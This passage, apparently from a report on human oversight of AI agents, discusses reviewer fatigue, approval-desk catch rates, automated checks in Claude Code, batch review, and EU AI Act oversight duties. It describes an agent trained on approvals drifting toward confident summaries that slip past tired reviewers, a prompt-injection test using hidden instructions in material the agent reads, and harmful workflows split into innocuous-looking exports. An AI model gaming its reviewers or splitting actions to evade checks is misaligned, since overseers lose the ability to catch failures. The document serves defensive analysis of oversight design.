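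The evidence that working with agents erodes reviewers' skill is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on falling vigilance and critical thinking, developers' accounts of losing touch with code they have to review, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these sources measures whether a reviewer catches fewer failures in her twentieth month than in her first. An assessor should therefore treat loss of skill as a plausible defeater of unknown size. The company can address it by repeating the test and, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, by having reviewers regularly do some of the work without the agent.

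Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the agent could get harder to check while the reviewers stay the same. Suppose the developer trains the agent on approvals, counting each accepted request as a success. A tired reviewer accepts whatever reads smoothly, so the training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without the agent intending it. They present this as a possibility. A company can prevent it by not using the desk's decisions as training data. If it does use them, each round of training should count as a new version of the agent.

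### If the reviewers fall short

After a failed test, the company can make the failures easier to see, send people fewer requests, rely more on an automated check, stop counting on the person, or combine these options.

**Making failures visible.** An agent can do harm through several actions that each look harmless. For example, three exports of 20,000 records might each seem routine but together copy the whole customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests four approval screens for this problem on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen, who each make 12 decisions. Two of the screens show the same facts. One lists the agent's earlier actions by time, and the other links them to the request and organises them around their cumulative consequences. If the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their decisions comes from the arrangement.

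A company redesigning its screen could repeat that comparison with more people. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example of 30 reviewers, the 240 decisions on each screen carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. Results from unpaid volunteers recruited through social media are also a poor guide to how the five people at the desk would perform.

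Other changes make the reviewer think before she decides. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking her what evidence would change her mind, or having her record a decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. In the trial with heart sounds, doctors who decided first did no better overall, so each such change needs its own test.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer chains of work. It recommends placing human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

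Suppose the company identifies 150,000 requests a year that it considers harmless and lets them run without review. The reviewers then have nine minutes for each of the remaining 50,000 instead of a little over two, and about one request in 500 is dangerous instead of one in 2,000. Both changes should help them. But if 3 of the 100 dangerous requests were among the 150,000, those 3 would go through unreviewed. To keep total misses within 5, the reviewers would have to catch 95 of the other 97, or about 98%.

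In Yan's study, people who set their own rules saw fewer prompts but also blocked fewer unrequested actions, which is a reason for caution about this approach. The study is weak evidence against reducing the number of prompts, though. The session took about 11 minutes, so there was little fatigue for the rules to relieve. Yan also extended recruitment for the rules group alone after random assignment had ended.

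Relaxing approvals for an agent because of its record of reliability can also become circular. If that record consists of requests that reviewers accepted, every failure they missed counts in the agent's favour. The record has to come from audits or from the consequences of the agent's actions.

Some companies would rather review a finished batch of work than each step. This cuts interruptions and shows related actions together, but it can't prevent harm that is already done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, says that asking a person after an irreversible action is notification rather than control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, says that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. Batch review therefore suits deletions that the company can undo from a backup, but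 not exports.

**One option is to automate the check and test it together with the person.** Anthropic chose this for its coding agent, Claude Code, and on 22 October 2026 it announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Anthropic notes that its published data are specific to Claude Code, so under the rule for credit they provide little evidence about the other apps, whose users and actions may be quite different.

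A person is still involved when the check is automated, because Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user then decides whether to approve the actions of an agent that has just tried several things the check classified as dangerous. The experiment with 1,053 testers did not cover this situation.

Testing the safeguards together also shows how much each one adds. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, attacked Claude Code with instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check. But without the check, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the models resisted almost all the attacks by themselves. The test therefore provides little evidence that the check adds protection beyond the models' own resistance,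 though it may add more against attacks that the models fail to resist.

Suppose a new automated check at the approval desk stops 60 of the 100 dangerous requests. To let no more than 5 through, the reviewers would have to catch at least 35 of the remaining 40. That is 87.5%, compared with 95% without the check, but the reviewers' old score on all 100 can't be used to show that they would reach it on those 40.

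**The company can give the person no credit**, keeping its reviewers but writing a safety case that would hold without them. For example, it might let the agent export only to approved addresses, and keep deleted and overwritten records for 30 days so that staff can restore them. This safety case still holds when a reviewer resigns, and engineers can test address blocking far more thoroughly than a person's attention. However, the restrictions make the agent less useful. Managers may also be tempted to cut the reviewers because the safety case no longer depends on them, though the reviewers may be the only people who would notice a failure the engineers never imagined. If the other safeguards can't meet the target alone, the company should not let the agent make those requests.

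### Redesign the job or replace the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic agree that today's approval prompts work badly, but they draw different lessons. Mitchell and colleagues blame the design, which makes users supervise an agent while doing their own work and follow more output than anyone can read. They therefore expect inattention, and think better design could reduce it. They propose planting known errors in the agent's work and giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. One advantage of these measures is that they don't rely on reviewers to notice their own fatigue.

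They admit that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes, and that people may dislike tools that make them rely less on AI. A larger weakness is that they list remedies without giving catch rates, and they call for research to evaluate those remedies.

Anthropic's measurements are a good reason to change the default for the average user. But the experiment tested the kind of prompt that Mitchell and colleagues criticise, so it can't show how well people would do with a better one. It also doesn't cover the personal review that Anthropic still recommends before high-stakes changes to live systems, so a company that wants credit for such reviews has to test them separately.

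The disagreement is about whether good design can get people to catch the failures that automated checks miss. A company could test this by giving the same seeded failures to the automated check, to reviewers using its old screen and to reviewers using a redesigned one. It could then count how many of the failures missed by the check were caught by each group of reviewers.

### What the law and the draft standards ask for

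The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text as of 27 July 2026, says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

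A company could meet the awareness requirement with a training slide. In the survey of 201 developers, those who had heard of AI agents causing security problems approved actions no more carefully than the rest. Article 14 sets no catch rate, false alarm rate or test. Its most specific requirement covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Even separate checks aren't independent if the same resemblance misleads both people.

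Organisations that use a high-risk system have duties too. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, explains that they must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An approval desk for a customer database would fall under Article 14 only if the agent's work belonged to one of the high-risk categories.

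Standards are supposed to turn the article into something engineers can check. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with public comment open until 7 October. Its table of contents lists clauses on reaction time, overload and, most relevantly, "Testing for automation bias". No heading mentions a catch rate or a pass mark, though the clause on testing could contain one, and the final version may differ. Until the standards are approved, companies have only non-binding guidance, such as that from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

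Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, with items such as "there is a stop button", with studies that measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and correct them. Checklists are cheap but can approve oversight that doesn't work. Studies are expensive, need expertise that small firms lack, and may not carry over from one setting to another. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could argue afterwards that whatever it did was the best option. They suggest combining checklists and studies, for instance by turning to a study when the checklist gives no clear answer. At the approval desk, this would mean the study never happened. The desk has trained reviewers, a refuse button and a warning about automation bias, so a checklist would give a clear answer, although the evidence in the desk's file supports a catch rate of only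 65%.
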